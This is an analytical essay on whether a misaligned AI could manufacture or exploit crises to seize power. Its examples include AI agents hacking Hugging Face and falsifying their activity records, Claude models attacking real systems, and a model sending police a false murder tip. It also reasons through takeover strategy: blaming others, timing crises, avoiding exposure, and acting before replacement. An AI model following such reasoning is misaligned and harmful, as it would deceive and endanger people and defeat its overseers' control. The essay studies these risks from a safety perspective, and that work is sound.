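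The agents avoided exposure better than one might expect. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know its agents were carrying out the attack. Activity fell sharply on 12 July when many of the agents' runs ended, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all minor. The investigators still worked out a great deal from what remained, but they began about two weeks after the attack, which would have been too late if the agents had wanted something they could gain in a day.

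Other AI systems have behaved differently. Anthropic investigated separate incidents in which its models attacked real systems during security exercises. Each involved a single copy of Claude, which kept to its assigned exercise and did not try to hide evidence. Some copies tried to stop. But when researchers edited a record of one incident to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

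### A false tip about a murder

An incident on 18 July looks, on the surface, more like a fabricated crisis. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One Philadelphia police page asked for information about unsolved murders. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the model sent in a false tip, posing as a person who might know something about the case. A filter removed the message as spam, so it never reached a detective, according to Associated Press' *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026).

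The model seems to have been completing a pointless exercise, with nothing to gain from misleading the police. Even so, the incident bears on three of the conditions. On the event condition, it shows that an AI can send a false report to the authorities without anyone asking for one, though getting the police to believe the report would have been much harder than producing it. An ordinary safeguard kept the response condition from being met at all.

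The incident also bears on how soon a manufactured crisis would be exposed. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after the message. A manufactured crisis like the one at Mukden would have served its purpose long before then. But nobody had been looking for the author of a message in a spam folder, and investigators would have tried much harder if the tip had led to an arrest or a riot.

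### What people did next

The two companies responded by restricting their AI systems. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*). It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), this training now runs without live internet access.

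Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, as it announced in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It has also built a system that monitors for models trying to break out of a test environment or getting onto the internet unexpectedly. The system blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

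On this evidence, a crisis that people trace to an AI leaves AI systems able to do less than before, which should discourage an AI hoping to gain from disorder. The Reichstag fire led to new powers for the people already in office. In these incidents, the developers were in that position, and they used it to reduce what AI systems could reach, including systems that had done nothing wrong. The effect has limits, since OpenAI's second pause lasted only 11 days and the company then went back to training its most capable models. But even a mild response worked against a system that wanted more access.

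But the evidence covers only disorder that people traced to AI. An AI that was good at manufacturing crises would try to put the blame elsewhere, and the response could then be quite different. If a government believed that a foreign state was behind a wave of cyberattacks, it might give its own AI systems more access so they could defend its networks. In the story by Yudkowsky and Soares, Sable benefits from this kind of mistake. The incidents of 2026 are not a test of this possibility, because none of the systems was trying to create an opening. The false tip suggests, though, that one part of the deception may be easy, since a message on a website looks as if a person wrote it unless something reveals that an AI sent it.

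These incidents also don't show that people usually find out in time, because the public record includes only incidents that somebody eventually noticed. Both the break-in and the false tip were over before the company responsible understood what had happened. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last. Later systems could be better at hiding what they do, although developers are also watching more closely than they were in July.

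Restrictions can only deter a system that expects to be affected by them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and most of their activity had ended by the middle of July, so the pauses in August and September did not hinder them. An AI with long-term aims would have much more to lose from restrictions, and so more to gain from making sure someone else was blamed.

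## Can AI progress multiply crises without any AI intending it?

An AI might find more openings than it would by chance, even if no AI tried to create one. The research that makes AI systems more capable also changes the world around them, and some of those changes may cause crises. Capability and openings would then increase together because they share a cause, much as skilled burglars and empty houses went together in the resort towns.

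Suppose that AI progress over the next decade is equally likely to be slow or fast, and that the yearly chance of a serious crisis is 10 percent if it is slow and 30 percent if it is fast. The overall yearly chance is then 20 percent. Suppose too that a very capable AI appears in one in five slow decades and four in five fast ones. Someone who learns only that such an AI exists should now think fast progress 80 percent likely, and put the yearly chance of a crisis at 26 percent. AI capability and crises are therefore not statistically independent. But locking that one AI in a sealed test machine would not make crises any less likely in a fast decade. The openings that crises create are exogenous for each AI, even though AI progress as a whole causes some of them.

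Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, give a general reason to expect something like this. They think the main danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, is that it would amplify human power and human contradictions, whether or not it was hostile. They argue that societies have survived inconsistent values and poor institutions partly because events moved slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes, and that AGI would remove this margin of error. The paper describes a mechanism but doesn't measure how large the margin is. Faster thinking could also help people correct mistakes.

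### Rivalry between states

States may come into conflict over AGI before anyone has built it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain how a race between the United States and China could make war more likely. The race would speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. It would also make the balance of power harder to judge, because nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Both sides might therefore go to war expecting to win. Each might also fear that the other was about to pull far ahead, perhaps far enough to find and destroy its nuclear submarines.

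Not everyone shares the last worry. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome a nuclear power's countermeasures. Others expect spying to eliminate any lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack. That is possible, but Lebow found that states mostly let favourable moments pass, which is some reason to doubt that they would.

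There is good evidence of rivalry over AI. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The evidence that this rivalry is bringing war closer is much weaker. Rendall and colleagues themselves think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they reason from theories of how wars start because there is no record of an AI race causing one.

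A war started by fear of future AI might also come too early to help an AI take over. If it began next year, existing AI systems might be unable to exploit it. It could still contribute to a later takeover if it left poorly controlled AI systems in service.

### Harms that make each other worse

A polycrisis is a set of crises that aggravate one another. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, describes how AI might cause one. AI would first have to cause several kinds of harm, and Bales considers cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, biological weapons, accidents, unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. These harms would then have to interact and do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. Finally, the total damage would have to be large enough to cause or be a catastrophe.

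The argument depends most on how the harms interact. Bales suggests that some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with the rest. Inequality can lead to unrest, which weakens the state. Frequent emergencies use up staff and money, as Covid did in Britain, where the health services had little spare capacity at the peaks. Rich people can buy protection from many of these harms, so they have less reason to address them. Disinformation makes it harder for a country to agree on what is wrong.

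Harms may also form a loop. Disinformation might damage the economy, and the resulting unemployment might alienate people and make them more likely to believe disinformation. The total harm depends on the ratio between the harm in each round of the loop and the harm in the round before. If each round causes half as much harm as the last, the total stays below twice the harm of the first round. If each causes 90 percent as much, the total approaches ten times the first round's harm, and if the harm doesn't shrink between rounds, the total grows without limit. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI, and Bales does not estimate it.

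The evidence for the individual harms is uneven. When he finished the paper in February 2025, Bales judged AI-written text to be roughly as persuasive as human writing, and thought disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on elections by then. AI has since beaten expert persuaders in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the covert chatbot tested by Velez and colleagues hardly moved opinion, so AI's ability to persuade has advanced further than its demonstrated effect. Bales accepts that the harm from unemployment might be temporary, since AI may create new work as it destroys old work. His example of an expensive cyberattack, WannaCry, cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, but it happened in 2017, before attackers had language models.

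Bales thinks that an AI takeover is more plausible during a polycrisis than in society today. If powerful people have already handed much of their control to AI systems, those systems would need less capability to take the rest. The attempt would also be less risky, so an AI with only a moderate desire for power might make it. This is the threshold effect, and here AI progress causes the disorder that lowers the threshold.

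He argues only that all this is plausible enough to deserve study. He deliberately leaves out most of AI's benefits to examine how things could go badly wrong. We therefore can't conclude from his model whether AI will make the world more or less stable on balance.

### A gradual loss of human influence

People might also lose control without any visible crisis. AI could do more and more work faster or more cheaply than people, and companies and governments that refused to use it would fall behind those that did. Eventually AI systems might make most of the decisions that shape society. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call this process gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper. Bales cites the paper for the idea that a society driven by AIs instead of people will probably become less friendly to people.

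Gradual disempowerment gives AI systems more affordances under ordinary conditions. If it went far enough, a misaligned AI would hardly need a crisis, just as the burglar in the example would no longer need the family to leave for a wedding if they hired her as a live-in caretaker. Until then, gradual disempowerment probably makes each crisis more useful to a misaligned AI, because fewer people remember how to run things without AI.

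It is hard to test whether the process has begun, because each step looks like an ordinary business decision. Bales illustrates the danger with simple cases, such as a government that pursues economic growth through heavily polluting industry and leaves its citizens no better off. He admits that the world already works partly like this. He expects AI to make it worse, partly because AI could act on a larger scale and because nobody has experience of a society run by AI. His reasons justify concern more than they justify a forecast.

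### The outages of November 2026

The most concrete evidence comes from infrastructure. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a week in which large systems failed one after another.

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and workplace tools, worldwide | In part, a hidden defect in a network fix that the company began installing in the summer |
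| 13 November | The US aviation authority's network, which halted flights nationwide for over four hours | A malfunction in the network |
| 16 November | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected its hardware |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance |

Many people suspected an attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the failures "completely unrelated", and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said officials had looked closely and found no cyberattack or coordinated effort by another state, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

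The NSA case is probably linked to AI through people's efforts to make their systems safer. AI had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run many websites, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Clayton blamed this patching for the NSA's trouble, saying that some systems did "not come back up" afterwards. Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, reported the next day that a source had confirmed the PHP explanation, but that it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw in question.

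Patching may have contributed to other outages too. Experts told The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) that emergency fixes had become a major cause of some failures. The newspaper's summary puts the number of flaws Microsoft fixed that month at more than 1,200, nearly 20 times the figure for the year before. If each fix had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious outage, 60 fixes would have about a 6 percent chance of causing at least one, and 1,200 would have about a 70 percent chance. (The 1 in 1,000 is invented.)

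Rubio and the experts could both be right. A rush to patch could produce many failures that have different immediate causes and are otherwise unconnected, just as an icy morning can produce many separate car accidents. But the public evidence clearly ties only the NSA outage to the rush, and bad luck could explain much of the rest.

Nobody seems to have given an AI system new powers because of the outages. They disrupted the NSA's internal network for three days, and Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, reports that the wider run of failures set off panic buying. But the NSA said that its critical capabilities remained fully operational, and officials had publicly ruled out an attack within a week of the first failure. The greater danger may be that when innocent failures are common, officials take longer to recognise a deliberate one. Hackers did breach an unclassified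 CIA system in a separate incident that came to light later in the month.

### Emergencies that people create with AI

AI progress could also give more people the ability to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that even dictators need soldiers and officials to obey them. Advanced AI could replace those people with systems loyal to one leader. A company executive might build secret loyalties into AI that the army later uses, or a few people might keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

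President Yoon's martial law failed in South Korea in 2024 partly because the security forces were somewhat hesitant to carry out his orders. Autonomous weapons that put the president's orders above the law would have obeyed without hesitation.

Forethought expects crises to make such systems easier to introduce. War, or the threat of it, may lead armies to deploy AI without proper safeguards. A pandemic, natural disaster or political upheaval may prompt a head of state to install AI under emergency powers, with little oversight. AI may itself cause some of the upheaval by eliminating jobs, intensifying competition between states or provoking bitter disputes over whether AI systems should have rights. Forethought cites research that links this kind of upheaval to coups and the erosion of democracy.

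In one of its invented scenarios, a head of state with exclusive access to superhuman AI manufactures a crisis. He uses the AI to carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, lets a foreign power take the blame, invokes emergency powers, and eventually dissolves the legislature.

A misaligned AI could gain from an emergency like this if its user didn't know it was misaligned. Forethought says that such a coup might well succeed for a time, until the AI systems seized power themselves. The leader would have supplied the crisis, the scapegoat, the weapons and the suspension of oversight. The AI would also be less likely to be exposed than if it had acted alone, since investigators who uncovered the plot would find a human plotter and might not investigate the AI.

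This works only for an AI that seems loyal but isn't. A loyal AI would leave the leader in charge, which would be a different disaster. Forethought points out that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned. If the plot failed, the authorities might also shut down every system the plotter had used.

Whether the AI created its own opportunity would depend on its part in the plan. If the leader thought of the emergency himself and the AI only took advantage of it later, the AI exploited a crisis. If the AI, as his adviser, steered him towards an emergency for its own ends, it manufactured a crisis through him. An AI that carried out the attack on orders, while hoping to benefit, falls in between, because it helped cause a crisis that another system might have caused in its place.

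These scenarios are hypothetical, and Forethought said in April 2025 that they required AI far more advanced than anything then available. People have often been willing to attempt coups. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though very few in mature democracies. Forethought hopes that many would-be rulers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. If so, rules that keep any one person from controlling too many military AI systems could prevent most attempts.

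### Could AI make crises rarer?

AI progress might instead make the world calmer. The patches that caused trouble in November also closed holes that attackers could have used, and a few days of disruption may be better than another WannaCry. Rendall and colleagues list ways AGI could promote peace. Economic growth might ease tensions, AI could help monitor arms control agreements, and leaders with better information might misjudge one another less often. Better forecasts could give governments time to prevent a crisis, and AI could help them respond once one began. Bales allows that AI might strengthen cyber defence and make states more capable.

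If these benefits were large enough, the correlation would be negative, and very capable AI would arrive in a world with fewer openings than today's. But some of the benefits carry risks. Forethought considers a more capable state dangerous because a leader could use cheap AI labour to watch opponents and prosecute them selectively. Governments that relied on AI to manage emergencies would also need to be able to trust it.

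The balance may also change over time. Justin Cappos, a security researcher quoted by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, says AI is not quite as good at fixing flaws as at exploiting them. If that remains true for a few years, attackers and hurried patches could cause more disruption at first, and better software could reduce it later. The early years might then be more dangerous, if AI systems were already capable enough to take advantage of the disruption.

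Counting wars would take too long to settle the question. Suppose the yearly chance of a major war is known to have been 2 percent, and AI raises it to 3 percent. Detecting the change would take about 800 years. Over that period the expected number of wars would be 24 instead of 16, roughly the smallest difference that chance would rarely produce. An answer would come sooner from counting smaller, more frequent events, such as serious outages, successful cyberattacks and military confrontations that stop short of war.

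Simple trends in these events could mislead, because any two things that increase over time will appear related. Researchers would learn more by comparing countries or industries that adopted AI at different speeds, allowing for how wealthy and digital they already were. For each outage, investigators would need to record whether a patch caused the outage, whether AI had found the flaw it fixed, and how many organisations that delayed the patch were attacked. To test whether harms interact as Bales expects, researchers could check whether places recover more slowly from two emergencies at once than their recovery from each alone would suggest.

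None of these figures would measure how many of the crises gave an AI an opening it could use. That would require records of how institutions handled their AI systems during each emergency, including how often they granted new access without the usual checks and how long they took to withdraw it. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their systems after the incidents of 2026. Armies and governments facing a war might loosen restrictions instead, and few of them are likely to publish the details.

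## What would stay outside even a very capable AI's control?

An AI that starts a crisis can't control how people respond, and it needs at least some of their decisions to favor it. It may also lose control of the crisis, help a rival, damage the machines it runs on, or lead people to guard AI more closely. Greater capability would reduce all of these problems, though not equally, but an AI capable enough to overcome all of them might not need a crisis.

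### Other people choose how to respond

Around 1960, when many people feared that a false alarm or a rogue officer might set off a nuclear war, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident or mischief may frighten leaders, but someone still has to order the attack. Leaders are most tempted to do so if they expect to lose their own weapons by waiting. A country whose missiles could survive a surprise attack can take time to find out what happened, and its enemy, knowing this, can be calmer too. The same mischief may therefore start a war in one year but not in another. In 2024, for example, South Korea's drones drew only protests from the North.

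A more capable AI could predict reactions better. It could pick a moment when leaders were already nervous, or a plan like the one at Mukden, which would have worked however the Chinese commanders responded. But some reactions may be hard for anyone to predict, because the leaders have not made up their minds and may be swayed by whoever is in the room.

The AI could also keep trying. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of working, at least one of ten attempts will work about 65 percent of the time. That assumes failures cost nothing. Suppose each attempt also has a 10 percent chance of exposure, which puts an end to further attempts. The AI then has at most a 50 percent chance of ever succeeding, no matter how many times it is willing to try. In general, if *p* is the chance of success on each attempt and *e* the chance of exposure, the chance of succeeding before exposure is at most

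p / (p + e).

If exposure is twice as likely as success, this comes to one in three. Repeated attempts therefore help most when failures go unnoticed, as might happen when a provocation draws no reaction. The formula also gives every attempt the same odds, but the AI might learn from its failures, and people might grow suspicious after several strange incidents.

### Wars that an outsider starts

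A catalytic war is one that a third party provokes between two others. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction without being changed by it. During the Cold War, according to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, the main fear was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. By 1962, the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* had published a paper on the idea, Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war*. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) points out that a country with two nuclear-armed adversaries might expect to benefit if they fought each other.

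Because the outsider gains from what the others lose, catalytic war is especially relevant to an AI with no army or office.

James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, has revived the idea in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021). He acknowledges that many people considered it unworkable, but argues that new technology has made it more plausible, even for groups that could never build a bomb. In a later article for the Modern War Institute, he explains that leaders now have more information to sort through and less time to do it, and that in a crisis they tend to assume the worst about an enemy. Rendall and colleagues likewise worry that advanced AI could help third parties deceive governments on a large scale.

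Johnson's best example is from 2016, when a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded with a thinly veiled threat on Twitter, reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was fictitious, and the matter ended there. The false report provoked a minister into making a public threat, but that is far short of war, and Israel could simply deny the story. Johnson accepts that investigators or private diplomacy might defuse a more serious plot in the same way.

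No catalytic nuclear war has ever occurred. This is weak evidence that one is impossible, because we don't know of many failed attempts. Few countries have had both the means and a strong enough motive to start one, and any that did would have had to worry about fallout and about what the survivors would do on learning who had caused the war.

Conventional wars offer a few possible cases, but it is hard to tell how much the outsider contributed. In 1791 Catherine the Great of Russia told her secretary that she wanted to involve Austria and Prussia in France's affairs so that she would be free to act elsewhere. War broke out the next spring, and within weeks her army invaded Poland. But France declared the war, largely for its own reasons, so Catherine may have got her opportunity mostly by luck. Prussia, which she had hoped to keep busy in the west, then took a share of Poland. The wars with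 France continued on and off long after her death in 1796, and in 1812 they brought a French army to Moscow.

### Steering a crisis

Crises can be hard to stop even when everyone wants them to end. Schelling describes two countries that have put their forces on extraordinary alert. Each is fairly safe while it stays on alert, but whichever relaxes first gives the other a chance to attack. The alert also makes accidents and misunderstandings more likely. Faster decisions, vulnerable networks and false information have since added more randomness, according to a War on the Rocks article on Schelling's ideas.

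A conflict with the AI itself might be harder still to limit. Enemies can sometimes agree to spare each other's cities or keep the fighting within certain borders, because each has something similar to protect. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025), which treats war as a failure of bargaining, points out that an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory. The two sides might therefore find no obvious place to stop. An AI that wanted only a small crisis would have to take this into account.

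Suppose a plan needs ten reactions in a row to go as forecast. An AI that predicts each one correctly 90 percent of the time has about a 35 percent chance of getting all ten right. At 99 percent accuracy, the chance rises to about 90 percent. Better prediction would therefore help a lot, if people's reactions can be predicted that accurately.

The AI could also adjust its plan as it went along, or choose an aim that many different outcomes would serve. Getting a parliament to pass a particular law would require close control over events, while distracting opponents for a month could work almost however the crisis unfolded. But the plans that need the least control also tend to involve the most disorder, which could harm the AI.

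### What the AI could lose

AI systems run in data centres, which need electricity, replacement chips and people to maintain them. A catalyst is supposed to come through the reaction unchanged, but an AI whose hardware sat in one of the warring countries would have no such protection. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, identifies two developments that would end AI's dependence on people: AI that can do all the work people do, and robots that can keep the whole supply chain for computing going without them. Until then, a war that closed the chip factories would also harm the AI that started it. (Mohseni allows that the dependence might never end, if new tasks for people keep appearing.)

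An AI could respond by choosing a crisis that does little physical damage, such as a constitutional dispute, which need not cut off anyone's electricity. It could also be patient. If it values each year 1 percent less than the year before, a victory that takes 50 years to pay off is still worth about 60 percent as much as an immediate one. At 10 percent a year, it is worth about 0.5 percent as much. But however patient the AI is, it would have to survive those 50 years, and for that it would need power stations to keep running.

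Rivals might gain more from the disorder than the AI that caused it, as Prussia did in Poland. Knowing when the crisis will start gives that AI a head start, but perhaps only a short one over other AIs that follow events as closely. A secret deal to share the gains might help, but *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI agents may get little trust by default, from people or other agents, because they can deceive, hide their actions, and be easy to create or delete. Agents also face extreme pressure to betray each other when the stakes are high, as they would be here. Such deals would be easier if AIs had a reliable way to commit to them, though AIs that had made incompatible commitments might end up in conflict.

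A human rival could benefit too. A government that stayed out of the war might end up stronger than any country that fought, with its own AI systems intact.

Emergencies can also lead people to accept controls they would normally refuse. Schelling thought that if the superpowers came to the brink of war and lost all confidence in each other, "crash disarmament" might suddenly become a serious option. He thought each might also temporarily allow inspections it would never ordinarily permit. A similar scare involving AI could open data centres to inspectors. Even the much smaller incidents of 2026 led OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict their systems.

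An AI that shifted the blame for a crisis might avoid measures aimed at itself, but not general ones, such as disconnecting important networks from the internet. It could prepare several routes to power so that no single restriction blocked them all, but each additional route would be one more thing for investigators to find.

### Does a strong enough AI need a crisis?

In a framework he set out in 2024 and later expanded, Carlsmith asks when an AI would seek power that people did not intend it to have. The AI must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must care about results far enough in the future for the power to be useful. Seeking that power must also look better to the AI overall than its best alternative. That depends on how satisfied it is with the alternative, how much it wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how bad failure would be.

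Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal $10 million from her company, with a 50 percent chance of getting away with it. Suppose her present life is worth 40 points to her, getting away with the theft is worth 100, after allowing for guilt and a life on the run, and failing is worth minus 50. At even odds the theft is worth 25 points, so she stays honest. She would need at least a 60 percent chance of success to consider it. If a chaotic merger raised her chance to 70 percent, the theft would be worth 55 points and she would go ahead, even though her character and skills had not changed.

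According to Carlsmith, most of this calculation is unnecessary in the classic arguments about AI risk, which start from the premise that an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI doesn't need a crisis, can ignore the consequences of failure, and can use another method if it dislikes the first.

At the other extreme, a weak AI either can't start a serious crisis or, like van der Lubbe, has no way to benefit from one. Manufactured crises therefore matter most in a middle range of capability, where an AI would probably fail on an ordinary day but probably succeed in an emergency it could cause.

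This range has no sharp upper limit, because an AI that doesn't need a crisis may still find one useful, as the superintelligent U3 does in Clymer's story.

### How wide is the middle range?

Nobody has measured the middle range, but invented numbers can help identify what affects its width. Suppose an AI, like the employee, would act only if it had at least a 60 percent chance of success. Its chance on an ordinary day is now 10 percent and rises by 10 points a year as AI improves. A manufactured crisis would add 20 points, after allowing for the risk of exposure. The AI would find an attempt worthwhile from year 3 if it caused a crisis first, and from year 5 without one, so the middle range lasts two years.

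| What changes | When the middle range begins and ends | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 3 to year 5 | 2 years |
| The AI can't start a convincing crisis until year 4 | Year 4 to year 5 | 1 year |
| A crisis adds 40 points, not 20 | Year 1 to year 5 | 4 years |
| The ordinary chance rises by 40 points a year | Month 9 to month 15 | 6 months |
| The ordinary chance rises by 5 points a year | Year 6 to year 10 | 4 years |

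Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that, if capabilities rose extremely fast, the first superintelligent AI would be able to take over on its own. In that case, AI might pass through the middle range in weeks, with little time to plan a crisis or see how people reacted.

But he doesn't think this is obvious. The first superintelligence would arrive in a world that already had many slightly weaker AIs. Some of these would have helped to improve security and might be monitoring the new system, and competing developers' systems would be catching up. This would make a takeover harder on an ordinary day, which would widen the middle range. If defenders could hold the chance of a successful takeover on an ordinary day at 50 percent indefinitely, the AI in the example would always need a crisis, and the range would have no upper end. Good everyday security is still worth having because it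 delays the danger in every version of the example, but it may also lengthen the period in which an AI lacks only a crisis.

Much then depends on whether the defences also work during an emergency. If they limited the benefit of a crisis to 5 points, the range in the original example would last only six months. But if people relied on AIs to restrain one another, a crisis that tempted many of those AIs to defect at once, as Carlsmith fears, might add far more than 20 points.

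### Would an AI do better to get rich?

An AI in the middle range might prefer to stay within the law. Replying to Carlsmith's framework, Matthew Barnett argued that an AI could become very rich through trade and compromise instead of trying to seize everyone's property. War is wasteful and the AI might lose, so trade may be the better choice even for an AI that would probably win. He thinks human weakness makes people easier to defeat but also leaves less reason to defeat them. He adds that violent takeover attempts are far rarer than one would expect, given that most people don't fully share one another's values.

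In Carlsmith's terms, Barnett thinks the alternative to going rogue could be very good. If staying honest were worth 70 points to the employee instead of 40, she would need an 80 percent chance of success before she stole. An AI that needed an 80 percent chance would enter the middle range in year 5 instead of year 3 and leave it in year 7. Good lawful prospects would therefore delay the problem without shortening it, unless they were so good that no realistic chance of success would be enough for the AI to go rogue.

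Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, provides some support for Barnett. He models a superintelligent AI that places no value on human welfare, and concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't flee to a rival AI, and the AI is short-sighted. A patient AI that ruled people who couldn't escape would take only part of what they produced, because ruining them would leave less to take later. But this restraint applies once the AI is already in charge, so an AI that planned to rule moderately might still manufacture a crisis to gain power.

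Patience has the opposite effect in Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*. In his model, an AI receives a reward *r* in each period. It values each period at a fraction γ of the one before, and people shut it down with probability *p* per period. It can end that risk for good by taking control, at a one-time cost *C*. The two choices are worth

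cooperating: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

taking control: γr / (1 − γ) − C.

With γ at 0.99 and *p* at 1 percent, cooperating is worth about 50 times *r*, while taking control is worth 99 times *r* minus the cost of taking it. With γ at 0.9, the AI does slightly better by cooperating, even if taking control costs nothing. Thompson's patient AI spares people because it wants what they will produce, whereas Saklakov's AI has no use for their future output and may be switched off by them.

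Saklakov also assumes that every attempt succeeds. If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, even the patient AI needs about a 51 percent chance of success before an attempt is worthwhile, and a higher chance if the attempt has other downsides. A crisis that raised its chance from 40 to 60 percent could therefore make an attempt worthwhile.

Barnett's argument works best when both sides can make a deal and rely on it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises James Fearon's explanation of why even rational parties can fail to do so. They may hide how strong or determined they are, or have no way to guarantee they will keep their promises. Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely between AI and people. People may doubt that an AI will honour today's terms once it becomes more powerful. If a newer model is about to replace it, the AI may feel it has to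 act while it can.

A manufactured crisis also makes the choice between crime and trade less clear. A glazier who secretly breaks windows can still sell glass lawfully. An AI could likewise cause an emergency in secret, then gain from it through contracts and permissions that people gave it willingly, as Sable does. This might waste far less than a war, so the objection that war is wasteful applies less strongly. Exposure would still be a risk, and an AI that was already doing well would have more to lose.

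Mohseni thinks people could do badly even if the AI never fights, and he cites Barnett as taking the opposite view. A bargain guarantees people only what they would get if the bargaining failed, and that may be less than they had before AI existed. Suppose they need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were then. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about them has reason to agree to that share only if it would produce less than four-fifths as much without their help. Once it could produce just as much alone, it would have reason to agree only if they could destroy more than a fifth of its output.

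An AI that no longer needed people but could still be harmed by them would have a motive to manufacture a crisis, even if it never meant to fight. If the crisis left governments less able to retaliate, the AI could get better terms in later negotiations.

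## How much do risk estimates change if openings can be made?

Risk estimates can change a lot, in either direction. Two illustrations with invented inputs show this. In one, multiplying separate averages gives a risk of 15 percent when the true figure is 24 percent. In the other, an AI that only waits has a 20 percent chance of ever getting an opening. Trying to make one lowers that chance to 12.5 percent for a clumsy AI and raises it to 47 percent for a skilled one.

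### Multiplying averages

Suppose future AI is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that openings are more common if it is strong. Once we know which kind we have, the two chances in the table are independent, so we can multiply them within each column.

| | Weak AI | Strong AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI could use an opening | 5% | 80% | 42.5% |
| Chance of an opening | 10% | 60% | 35% |
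| Chance of both | 0.5% | 48% | about 24% |

Someone who knew only the first two averages might multiply 42.5 percent by 35 percent and get about 15 percent. That misses more than a third of the risk, because most openings occur in the world where the AI can use them. As with the burglars, the second factor should be a conditional probability, which here is 57 percent. In general,

P(both) = average × average + covariance,

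where the covariance measures how far the two chances rise and fall together. With two equally likely worlds, it is half the gap in one row times half the gap in the other. Here that is 37.5 percent times 25 percent, or about 9 percentage points.

The estimate of 15 percent could also be far too high. If people guarded strong AI so closely that it had openings only 10 percent of the time, while weak AI had them 60 percent of the time, the true figure would be 5.5 percent.

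The calculation is the same whatever makes openings more common in the strong world. The AI might create them, or rapid AI progress might cause crises that no AI intended.

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have a similar problem. Deng (2018) explains that putting average values into a risk model gives roughly the right average result only if the analyst leaves out "state-of-knowledge correlation". Suppose a reactor has two valves of the same design. The analyst knows they have the same failure rate, and thinks it is equally likely to be 1 percent or 9 percent. Squaring the average of 5 percent gives a 0.25 percent chance that both fail, but the true figure is 0.41 percent. The correlation comes from the analyst's uncertainty about the shared rate, not from one valve affecting the other. Someone unsure how capable future AI will be is in the same position, because that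 one unknown affects both rows of the table.

An average can also hide how different the possible worlds are. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent, but warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. In the table, the risk is 0.5 percent in one world and 48 percent in the other, so the average of 24 percent is far from both. People who must choose precautions before they know which world they are in still need the average.

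### Do published estimates make this mistake?

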